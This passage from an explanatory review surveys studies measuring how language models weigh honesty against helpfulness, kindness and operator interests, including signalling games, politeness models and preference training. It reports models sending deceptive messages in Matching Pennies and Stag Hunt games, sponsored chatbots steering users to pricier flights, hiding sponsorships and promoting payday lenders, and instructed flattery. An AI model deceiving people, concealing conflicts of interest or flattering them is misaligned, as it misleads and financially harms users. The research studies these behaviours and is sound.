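Under neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo behaved very differently from people. It endorsed only 19% of the mushroom statements, and 94% of those it endorsed were true. Base LLaMA 2 endorsed every statement when it answered directly, which suggests that about 31% of all the statements in the test were true. At a λ of 0.06, no lie available in the game helps the tourist enough to be worth telling. When instructions favoured helpfulness and allowed lying, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed 37% of the statements, and only 44% of those it endorsed were true.

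GPT-4 Turbo's λ of 0.75 under those instructions equals the human value under neutral ones. The endorsement curves, which plot the chance of saying a statement against how helpful it is, show the same correspondence. People's curve for false statements rose with helpfulness under neutral instructions, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's started to rise only once it had permission to lie. When Liu and colleagues call its responses human-like, they mean that it reacted to helpfulness and to instructions much as people do, although by default it was much stricter about truth.

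When asked to favour truth, people were fairly willing to say true things that didn't help, whereas GPT-4 Turbo still tended to stay silent. Its λ rose slightly, while the human value fell sharply. GPT-4 Turbo had almost no room to become more honest, though, and 99% of the statements it endorsed under this instruction were true.

Without chain of thought, the instructions barely affected GPT-4 Turbo's λ, which stayed between 0.15 and 0.18. GPT-4's stayed between 0.02 and 0.19. So for these two models, the most capable in the study, chain of thought seems to have mattered mainly by making instructions more effective. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's λ under neutral instructions and raised it when lying was allowed. In the first experiment, by contrast, chain of thought seemed to make models more helpful in general.

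The less capable language models didn't follow the instructions reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo's λ was lower with the helpfulness instruction than with the neutral one, the reverse of the human pattern. Without chain of thought, Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when its instructions stressed truth. Base Mixtral's λ was 1.00 in every condition, but this estimate is doubtful because the model's choices hardly depended on whether statements were true or useful.

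GPT-4 Turbo's written reasoning gives one possible explanation for its strictness. In one patch, the false statement "Red is worth −1" would have steered tourists away from the worst mushroom. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo chose silence, explaining that "a wrong fact could mislead the tourists in different circumstances". If this explanation is accurate, part of what λ measures as honesty is concern for the tourists' later choices.

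### Houses and restaurant meals

The third experiment kept the structure but replaced the mushrooms with more ordinary decisions. In one version the language model played an estate agent, and each house had a location and a style that contributed to its comfort. In the other it played a waiter, and each dish had a base and a protein. Liu and colleagues ran these versions only on the three OpenAI models.

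Without chain of thought, λ never exceeded 0.07 in either setting, whatever the instructions. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a stronger preference for honesty in realistic situations. That seems right for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, since at least 87% of the statements they endorsed were true. But under neutral housing instructions, only 49% of the statements GPT-3.5 Turbo endorsed were true, yet its λ was 0.00, which should indicate a speaker that cares only about honesty. Its β_S was 1, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. A λ of 0 can evidently also come from a speaker that stays silent most of the time and chooses badly when it does speak.

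With chain of thought and permission to lie, GPT-4 Turbo's λ was 0.75 in all three settings. This is some evidence that its weighting carries over from one topic to another, at least when the instructions and task structure stay the same. GPT-4's weighting did not carry over, as its λ dropped from 0.70 for mushrooms to 0.15 for houses and 0.13 for meals, although the helpfulness instruction used almost the same words for mushrooms and houses.

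GPT-4's change could still be reasonable. Choosing a bad house matters more than choosing a bland mushroom, and people might also hesitate to lie to someone buying a home. We can't tell from this experiment whether they would, because the human participants only did the mushroom task. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo behaves more like people in the housing version, but they are comparing its answers about houses with people's answers about mushrooms.

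They saw a similarity because GPT-4 Turbo now said true things even when they were unhelpful, if its instructions stressed honesty. These instructions also warned that an estate agent who stated false facts might lose their licence, while the mushroom guide's instructions had no such warning. In one published answer, GPT-4 Turbo could tell a buyer that the colonial style was worth +1. This was true, but the only colonial house available was the worst of the three. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the statement might lead the buyer to choose this house instead of the best one. It then described the goal as "to share true facts without misleading", but still endorsed the statement.

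No one appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments using language models from 2025 or 2026, so λ is unknown for current assistants. Researchers have since studied other conflicts, in which the lie usually benefits the speaker or a third party instead of the listener.

### When the speaker gains from lying

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight language models play simple two-player games. The main one was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they differ. The language model chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message in its own words, and the other player chose last. The prompt did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen ran 144 games in each condition and counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

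GPT-4 Turbo sent deceptive messages in 23 of the 144 games. It sent none when the other player had already chosen, which made a lie pointless, and only one when every outcome was worth zero points to both players. Llama 3 70B was the most deceptive, with 71 cases, but it had 25 cases when the other player had already chosen and 32 when there was nothing to win. Deception could not have gained it anything in those situations, so some of its mismatches between words and actions were probably errors.

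These results make GPT-4 Turbo's strictness in the mushroom game look more limited. Under neutral instructions it almost never endorsed a falsehood that would help a tourist, but it misled an opponent for its own benefit in 16% of competitive games. Bluffing is normal in many games, and language models have read plenty of examples, but they also deceived the other player in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating. Across the eight language models, Taylor and Bergen found 172 deceptive messages in this game. In 164 of them, the language model promised the cooperative option and then took the safe one.

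Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced deception in Matching Pennies to zero for GPT-4 Turbo and from 41 cases to 14 for Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama 3 70B still deceived in 58 cases. Taylor and Bergen also looked for a link between deception and reasoning ability, measured by a mathematics test. They compared the test scores with how much more each language model deceived in Matching Pennies than in three less tempting situations. Only one of the three correlations was statistically significant, and the evidence is weak because only seven language models had test scores.

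Instructions mattered much less in an experiment on biased advice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) used a classic economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an adviser knows the truth but wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat different. A listener who knows about the bias will discount precise claims, so in theory the adviser does best by giving only a rough range. The language models instead revealed nearly everything, but exaggerated by a constant amount that was larger when they were more biased. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the adviser's own payoff.

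Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the language models could use the theoretically best strategy. When the prompt included the right number of ranges, reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, but the other models almost never did. Lack of ability therefore does not fully explain why models did not adopt the strategy unprompted. The steady exaggeration matters more for measuring values, because it fits neither a speaker who puts truth first nor one who lies whenever lying is useful.

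The effect of reasoning also depends on the conflict. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on realistic moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and varied how large it was. Reasoning consistently made models from several families and of different sizes more honest. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

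This seems to contradict the finding that chain of thought makes language models more willing to say false things. One difference is that false statements in the mushroom game could help the listener, so thinking about the tourist's needs could give the models a reason to lie. GPT-4 Turbo also fits the newer pattern, since chain of thought made it stricter about truth under neutral instructions in the endorsement task. Yuan and colleagues also found that a language model's written reasoning often poorly predicted what it finally did, which is a reason not to rely much on GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its own choices.

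### Advertising and conflicts of interest

The problem is more practical for assistants that carry advertising, because the company that runs the assistant may gain from advice that costs the user money. Wu, Liu and colleagues studied this conflict in 23 language models from seven families in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. Two of the researchers had also worked on the mushroom experiments. The team used Grice's maxims to identify ways a sponsored assistant might fail a user, such as recommending a worse product or leaving out an important detail.

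In the first experiment, the language model worked for a flight-booking site, and its system prompt encouraged but did not strictly require it to favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost a little over half as much. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of language model, level of reasoning and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 language models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

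On average, language models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. Reasoning raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poorer users by 9, though the second change was not statistically clear.

Wu and colleagues then fitted an equation that plays the same role as the one for λ. They gave the language model the user's wealth and the site's commission, and assumed that

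log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission earned

Here β is the weight on the user's interests, γ is the weight on the company's, and α is a general leaning towards the sponsored flight. Most language models were sensitive to the user's interests, but they were less consistently sensitive to the commission. Wu and colleagues also tried a version with a single trade-off number, much like λ, but it fitted the choices less well. An equation with more adjustable numbers usually fits better, but the high values of α suggest a more specific reason, which is that much of the preference for sponsored flights didn't depend on how much money anyone stood to gain or lose.

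Another group partly reproduced these findings in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose by almost 80 percentage points when the user had $200,000 instead of $500, but hardly changed when the commission rose from 1% to 20%.

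Maier and colleagues also showed how much such rates depend on technical choices. They had three different AI judges classify the same replies, and the average rate was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the judge. An early attempt gave 5% because the judge reached its text limit while reasoning, before it could give a verdict. The original study's text and tables also disagree about some of the figures for individual language models. For these reasons, the broad pattern is more reliable than any particular percentage.

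In the original study, most language models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests, but many still didn't fully put the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time despite this instruction. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often even when told to serve only the company.

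Requests from the user worked better. Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table to the user's message, and the average rate for the ten open-weight language models fell from 47% to 1%. However, the request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The result shows that an explicit request from a user can override a mild preference from the operator, but not that the table itself made the difference.

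In a more worrying test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the assistant to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in at most 1% of replies. All the other language models that Wu and colleagues report on mentioned them in more than 60%. In the reproduction, the ten open-weight language models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 replies.

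None of these studies had people do the same job, so they can't show whether a human travel agent on commission would behave better. They do show that language models tend to avoid false statements more than omissions. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user had already chosen an airline without a sponsorship deal and asked to book it. Every language model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the price, duration or stopovers of either flight. But when the language models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out prices 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the most protective of users in the other tests, concealed the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it mentioned the sponsored flight.

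*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sponsored books. Language models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for others, by 96 percentage points. They also added caveats and warnings much more often to the other books than to the sponsored ones. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Without instructions to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way.

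The honesty term in the equations for λ would not measure most of this. An assistant that accurately describes an expensive flight but doesn't mention who is paying for the recommendation would get a perfect score for honesty.

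## How do language models weigh truth against kindness?

In the mushroom game, every statement is either true or false, and nobody's feelings depend on it. But when someone gives feedback on a friend's poem, the truth can hurt, and the speaker can soften it by being vague. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler et al., 2020) extended the RSA model to cover such situations, and researchers have since run its experiment on language models.

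In the running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann thinks it deserves zero, one, two or three hearts. Bob doesn't know which, so he starts by treating the four ratings as equally likely.

### How the politeness model works

The calculation again begins with a literal listener, but a phrase can now partly fit a rating. Yoon and colleagues asked 51 people which ratings each phrase fits. "Good" fits two and three hearts, for example, while "not terrible" also fits one heart to some extent.

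A first-order speaker, choosing words for this literal listener, wants both to tell the truth and to make the listener feel good. The number φ, from 0 to 1, is the weight the speaker puts on truth, and the remaining 1 − φ goes to kindness.

A more sophisticated listener knows that speakers can have both goals. If Bob is this kind of listener and hears "amazing", he realizes that the poem may have been wonderful or Ann may just want to be nice. He considers every combination of rating and φ, works out how likely Ann would be to say "amazing" in each case, and updates his beliefs about both. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because someone who wanted to be kind probably wouldn't say it.

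A second-order speaker anticipates this reasoning. If Ann is one, she has three goals, each with its own utility:

- Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to Ann's real rating after hearing her.
- Social utility is the number of hearts that Bob then expects his poem to deserve.
- Presentational utility is the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the φ that Ann wants him to see in her.

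Three weights, written ω, add up to 1 and combine the utilities:

Utility = ω_inf × informational + ω_soc × social + ω_pres × presentational − cost

The model's penalty on an utterance rises with the number of words, so it is larger for "wasn't terrible" than for "was terrible". Ann then chooses an utterance by the softmax rule, with optimality α. The parameter ω represents her own priorities, and φ now represents the impression she wants to make.

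These equations treat truth differently from the equations for λ. A vague but true statement counts as fully honest in the mushroom game, but here it loses informational utility because Bob learns less from it. A false statement loses less informational utility if Bob recognises that it is false. Informational utility therefore measures how well Ann informs Bob, with no separate penalty for lying.

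### Why "it wasn't amazing" can be the best answer

Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts. If Bob takes "It was terrible" literally, he assigns probabilities of 90%, 8%, 1% and 1% to zero, one, two and three hearts. For "It wasn't amazing", the probabilities are 33%, 33%, 30% and 4%. For "It was amazing", they are 1%, 1%, 8% and 90%, and for "It wasn't terrible", they are 4%, 30%, 33% and 33%.

A first-order speaker with a φ of 0.4 gets a utility of 0.4 × ln 0.33 + 0.6 × 1.05, or about 0.19, from "It wasn't amazing", where 1.05 is the number of hearts that Bob expects on average. The utility is 0.04 for "terrible", which is accurate but harsh, and −0.12 for "amazing", which is kind but very misleading. "It wasn't amazing" has the highest utility because it does tolerably well on both goals, but this holds only when φ is between about 0.34 and 0.48. The speaker says "terrible" when φ is above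 that range and "amazing" when it is below.

The second-order speaker has another reason to compromise. Suppose Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to be purely kind (φ = 0), balanced (φ = 0.4) or purely informative (φ = 1), and assumes an optimality of 3. Ann wants to seem balanced. She gives a weight of 0.3 to information, 0.2 to Bob's feelings and 0.5 to presentation. We can ignore the penalty for extra words.

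| Ann says | Bob's probability for zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is balanced | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 99% | 0.01 | 22% | −0.76 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 27% | 1.04 | 39% | −0.66 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 8% | 1.44 | 53% | −0.78 |
| "It was amazing" | 17% | 1.94 | 26% | −0.82 |

"It wasn't amazing" now has the highest utility. Without the presentational term, "It was terrible" would have scored highest, because information has more weight than kindness here. But a blunt answer makes Bob think that Ann doesn't care about his feelings, and a gushing one makes him think that she is only being nice. An indirect answer is better evidence that she cares about both informing him and being kind.

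"It wasn't terrible" is the best evidence that Ann is balanced. It would be her best choice if she put a weight of 0.7 on presentation and 0.15 on each of the other two goals, even though it isn't literally true of a zero-heart poem.

The result depends on Ann wanting to seem balanced. Yoon and colleagues show that a speaker who wants to seem kind is excessively positive. One who wants to seem informative is harsher than a speaker who simply wants to inform, because only harshness rules out kindness as a motive. They suggest that a group whose members all want to seem informative could therefore become overly critical.

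### What people chose

Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person read 12 scenes, one for every combination of four ratings and three goals. Ann's goal was to be informative, kind, or both. Participants chose what she would most likely say from eight possible answers, using one menu to select "It was" or "It wasn't" and another to select "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The researchers had developed their equations on similar earlier experiments, so they registered the final version and their analysis before collecting these data.

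People trying to be both honest and kind used more negation about bad work than people with only one of those goals. Murthy and colleagues illustrate this with "not amazing", but the phrases that stood out for work rated zero hearts were "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad". Nobody had told participants to care about the image of Ann, the speaker, but Yoon and colleagues expected that concern to arise by itself when a speaker couldn't be fully honest and fully kind at once.

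They then compared the full set of equations with six simpler versions. The full version explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. Removing social utility reduced this to 96%, removing presentational utility to 92%, and keeping only informational utility to 83%. Versions without informational utility explained at most 23%. Such percentages can be high simply because people almost never chose some of the answers, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which penalise needless flexibility. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full version than under the next best. Only the full version reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when people with both goals judged zero-heart work.

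The table gives the best-fitting numbers for people in each goal condition.

| Goal | ω_inf | ω_soc | ω_pres | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weight on kindness rises, as expected, from 0.02 when people were trying to inform to 0.31 when they were trying to be kind. The weight on information is the same in two of the conditions, and φ is almost the same for "kind" and "both". Presentation has the largest weight in every condition, even when the goal was only to give accurate feedback.

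These numbers depend heavily on the equations. In the version without social utility, φ in the kind condition is 0.04 instead of 0.37. In the version without presentational utility, people with both goals put a weight of 0.54 on information instead of 0.36. So the table doesn't directly measure how much people care about truth. Its numbers are meaningful mainly in comparison with others from the same equations.

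Fausto Carcassi and Michael Franke proposed a rival account in *How to handle the truth* (2023). In their model, politeness comes from only two goals: to be sufficiently truthful and informative, and to be kind. The speaker chooses what to convey, possibly stretching the truth, and how to express it. Ann might decide to speak as if the poem deserved one heart, then pick the words that best describe a one-heart poem. Carcassi and Franke argue that their model is simpler and more general than an earlier politeness model, and that it accounts better for data from an earlier experiment. If they are right, people can be indirect without trying to manage an impression, and the large values of ω_pres may reflect the choice of equations more than people's motives.

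Both accounts simplify kindness. Yoon and colleagues define it in their equations entirely by how good Bob believes his poem to be. They acknowledge that a version that considered the future could help explain why being informative is often nice. For example, Bob may be grateful for the bad news if he is about to enter a competition. The equations also have no term for the relationship between speaker and listener. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of language-model agents, explains that in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's influential theory of politeness, a speaker's strategy depends heavily on power, social distance and the size of the request. The weights can't reflect whether Ann is Bob's teacher or his oldest friend unless researchers fit them separately for each case.

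### Language models given the same eight answers

Murthy and colleagues ran the task on language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the scenes and the eight answers but replaced the hearts with one to five stars, because language models were trained on many online reviews. The answers appeared as multiple-choice options in random order. In a separate task, the language models answered yes or no to whether each phrase fitted each rating, so that the equations could use the language models' own interpretations of the words. The researchers also dropped the penalty for longer phrases, since a long option takes no more effort to pick than a short one.

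The language models answered three versions of the question. The third-person version was about what one character would say to another, as in the human study. The first-person version was "What should I say?", as a user might ask an assistant. The second-person version was "What would you say?", which put the model in the speaker's position. Most of the published estimates are averages over the three versions.

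When the prompt specified no goal, the language models mostly favoured being informative, and more so with reasoning switched on. Compared with no reasoning, a low level of reasoning raised φ by 0.228 on average and a medium level by 0.211. These are large differences, since φ runs from 0 to 1. They would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes language models more honest.

However, the comparison changes more than the amount of reasoning.

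| Developer | No reasoning | Low and medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o4-mini |

GPT-4o and o4-mini are different systems with different training, and any of those differences could have raised φ. The same is true of the other two pairs. (The paper's description of its methods also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, but its results and appendix name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) Only the comparison between low and medium reasoning keeps the language model the same. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those levels were limits of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The two levels produced no significant difference in φ. A little reasoning may have the whole effect and more may add nothing, as Murthy and colleagues' wording implies, but the results would look much the same if reasoning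 had no effect and the newer systems were more informative for other reasons.

The differences in the ω weights were less consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with low reasoning had a higher weight on information and a lower weight on kindness than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's pair differed in the same direction on information, but the difference in kindness was not statistically clear. Google's pair did not differ significantly on any of the three weights.

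### When the prompt sets the goal

Murthy and colleagues also told the language models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to do both. Telling them to be informative raised φ sharply, to well above the human value, and produced a high ω_inf. Telling them to make someone feel good lowered φ sharply and moved weight from information to presentation. When they were told to do both, φ was lower and more balanced than the default. The pattern was similar for models from all three developers.

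People's φ, by contrast, ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49. Murthy and Qian conclude that language models are easily manipulated into giving up one value for another, whereas people would keep more of a balance.

The instructions differed, though. In the human study, Ann wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback", so she could still be informative. The language models were told, in both the system prompt and the question, to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback", which meant choosing between the two. A person who took that instruction literally might also have called every cake amazing, so some of the extra movement in φ could come from the wording.

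The change of scale creates a smaller problem. Social utility is measured in rating points, and the best and worst ratings are 4 points apart on the language models' star scale but 3 points apart on the heart scale used with people. A given ω_soc therefore influences the language models' choices more than people's. The default φ has no human equivalent, because every participant in the original experiment had a stated goal.

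*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* gives some independent support to the idea that language models follow a stated goal more single-mindedly than people do. Its experiment used an artificial language to separate how much a form helped the speaker succeed from how often other speakers used it. In the baseline condition, people favoured the more successful form but were still influenced by usage they had seen recently. Language models relied almost entirely on the instructions and didn't combine the two influences.

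### A pattern for flattery

Murthy and colleagues wanted to know if the weights could identify sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They predicted that a sycophantic speaker would have a high ω_pres and a low φ, ω_inf and ω_soc. Such a speaker tries hard to seem kind but cares little about informing the listener or how the listener feels.

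The language models from all three developers showed this pattern when instructed to make someone feel good. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and low reasoning, although this again compares different systems. By contrast, people's ω_soc was highest in the kind condition, at 0.31, and their φ was no lower than when they had both goals.

The idea is attractive because it distinguishes kindness from the appearance of kindness, which counting compliments can't do. But the two are hard to separate with only eight answers. In the worked example, making Bob feel good and making Bob think that Ann is purely kind rank the four statements in the same order, from "It was amazing" at the top to "It was terrible" at the bottom. Only subtler differences in how often the speaker picks each phrase at each rating can distinguish the two motives. A high ω_pres with a low ω_soc is therefore fairly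 weak evidence that a language model prioritises appearing kind over making the listener feel good.

The test also produced flattery by instructing language models to please. A language model that flatters users without being told to might have different weights. Murthy and colleagues suggest trying the method on language models that researchers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a much better test.

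### How closely the choices match people's

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) stayed closer to the original experiment. It kept the heart scale and the "not necessarily" wording, and added a default condition with no stated goal. Eleven language models answered each of 208 scenes 30 times. Zhao and Hawkins compared the answers directly instead of fitting weights.

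The table shows how well each language model's choices matched people's, and which of the model's own goal conditions its default behaviour most resembled. It leaves out the four base versions. All the figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Language model | Match with people | Default and "both" | Default and "informative" | Default and "kind" |
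|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Larger language models generally matched people better, and the smallest often failed to do the task at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its size doesn't obviously explain why.

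Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest average error, reproduced the main human effect. When given both goals for work that deserved zero hearts, it preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". Its choices also closely matched people's at two and three hearts. But language models usually gave the same answer for each combination of rating and goal, whereas people spread their choices over several. Varying the speaker's gender, occupation or background didn't produce a similar spread. Some of this difference is expected because the human figures combine many people, each of whom may have been quite consistent.

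Zhao and Hawkins report that language models matched people worst when the goal was to be informative, because they sometimes softened criticism that people would have stated directly. Murthy and colleagues found the opposite, with an instruction to be informative pushing language models further towards truth than people. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference, as "rather than make someone feel good" in Murthy and colleagues' study leaves less room for tact than "not necessarily" in Zhao and Hawkins's. This is only a guess, because the two studies also tested mostly different language models.

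The claim about informative feedback also depends on the choice of statistic. For Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary correlation with people was 0.70 in the informative condition and 0.92 when the speaker had both goals. The rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.64, which reverses the order. Ordinary correlation is sensitive to how often people and language models chose the popular answers, while rank correlation also gives weight to the order of rarely chosen answers.

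The results for language models' default behaviour also depend on the type of correlation used. By rank correlation, seven of the 11 models behaved by default most as they did when told to be both informative and kind, and four most as they did when told only to be informative. By ordinary correlation, the numbers were five and six. No model's default most resembled its behaviour when told only to be kind, on either measure. This agrees with Murthy and colleagues' finding that the default leans towards information, and it is more robust than any ranking of particular models.

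### What changes in free writing

Choosing among eight phrases is an unnatural way to talk about a poem, so Zhao and Hawkins removed the options and asked 156 people to write what the speaker would say. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B responded to the same scenes, with instructions to keep their answers as short as possible.

The phrases from the original experiment mattered much less when people and language models could say anything. Of the 1,248 answers, 527 contained the kind of adjective evaluation that Yoon and colleagues studied, and only 35 of those (under 3% of all answers) used negation for politeness. As in the fixed-option task, both people and models used negation mostly for low ratings, but they usually found another way to be tactful.

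In one scene, the task was to give feedback that was both informative and kind on a zero-heart poem. A participant wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." A language model praised the effort and the poem's potential, then said that the rhythm and flow could be better. Language models often combined a compliment with a suggestion when the rating was low. Unlike "it wasn't terrible," the suggestion gives the poet something to work on. Still, the poet wouldn't guess from either the participant's answer or the model's that the poem deserved zero hearts.

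Zhao and Hawkins also sorted the tactful phrases using Brown and Levinson's theory. Positive politeness builds rapport, for example by complimenting the listener or showing interest. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener, such as by hedging with "perhaps" or making suggestions indirectly. Both people and language models used more positive politeness as ratings rose. People tended to use less negative politeness for good work, but language models kept using it. Zhao and Hawkins worry that hedged praise could make listeners think the speaker's opinion is lower than it is, though they did not test this.

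The difference between people and language models was statistically clear but small, at 0.023 on a measure of how far two distributions diverge, where 0 means they are identical. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the first labels, and the researchers then checked every label by hand. GPT-4.1's labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.073, about three times the difference between people and models. Without the manual check, these errors could easily have hidden or distorted the result. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* cites Zhao and Hawkins's advice on manual review as its reason for having people check its politeness manipulation.

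A separate analysis suggests that language models adapt their wording to the goal more distinctly than people do. Zhao and Hawkins trained simple classifiers to guess which of the four goal conditions had produced an answer. The classifiers were right about 70% of the time for language models' answers and 40% for people's, compared with 25% for random guessing. This fits the finding that goal prompts shift language models more than people. But the difference in accuracy may partly reflect people's more varied writing styles, since the human answers came from 156 people and the others from only three language models.

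### Which answers human judges preferred

Another 156 people compared a language model's answer with a human's answer to the same scene, and preferred the model's 66% of the time. They preferred it most often when the goal was to be informative (72%) and least often when no goal was stated (about 58%).

The judges also compared answers written for the stated goal with answers written for a different goal, and chose the matching answer in 66% of the human pairs and 75% of the language-model pairs. When the answers were written for different ratings, the judges chose the matching one in 71% of the human pairs and 76% of the language-model pairs. The language models' answers therefore conveyed the speaker's opinion and purpose at least as clearly as the human answers did, so the models didn't win just by being pleasant about everything.

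The reason the judges liked these answers is less clear. Preferred and rejected answers used similar words and politeness strategies, and a classifier could tell them apart only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some judges ignored the rating and the goal and picked whichever answer sounded nicer. Judges did prefer answers that matched the rating, which shows that many paid attention, but they may still have favoured pleasant wording when both answers were reasonable. The judges were also bystanders, and Bob might prefer a different answer, especially if he has to decide whether to read the poem in public.

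We don't know which weights on truth and kindness would best describe these free-written answers. The softmax rule needs a list of everything the speaker could have said, and free writing has no such list. Murthy and colleagues tried having language models generate the alternatives, but smaller models couldn't produce a set that covered the full range of opinions. The researchers also had trouble putting the probabilities that language models assign to such phrases into the equations.

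## Which stages of training shape these weightings?

The weights fitted to commercial language models describe finished products, so they don't show how training produced those weights. Liu and colleagues' pairs of base and chat versions don't show this either, because each developer changed many things at once between the two. Murthy and colleagues therefore trained open language models themselves and fitted the politeness model to their answers at intervals during training.

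### How preference training works

RLHF learns from a preference dataset of compared answers. People or an AI system can make the comparisons. The network that scores answers is called the reward model, and developers usually build it from an existing language model.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs in the dataset to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need new answers or a separate reward model.

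Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that reward-based training approximates:

P_trained(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(b × reward)

The number b is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose one language model initially calls a bad cake "terrible" 80% of the time and "not amazing" 20% of the time, while another does the reverse. Both then receive the same training, in which "not amazing" earns 1 point more than "terrible". If b is 1, the models remain far apart, with the first saying "not amazing" 40% of the time and the second 92%. If b is 5, both say it at least 97% of the time.

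### Eight training runs

Murthy and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used two preference datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback is synthetic and emphasises following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The researchers expected UltraFeedback to increase the weight on information, and thought HH-RLHF might favour the social and presentational goals.

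The researchers trained two language models on two datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. Each run began with one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the language model learns to imitate the preferred answers, followed by one pass of DPO or PPO. At evenly spaced checkpoints during this second pass, the language model answered the questions about cakes and poems, and the researchers estimated φ and ω.

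The datasets had roughly the expected effects. Both language models ended with a higher ω_inf after UltraFeedback and a higher ω_soc after HH-RLHF, although the difference in ω_soc was clearer under DPO. But the starting language model seemed to matter more than the dataset. Qwen had a higher ω_inf and a lower ω_pres than Llama with every dataset and method, and its ω_soc was generally a little lower too. Changing the dataset altered how each language model's weightings changed during training, but did not make the two language models converge. The largest changes in all four numbers came in the first quarter of training.

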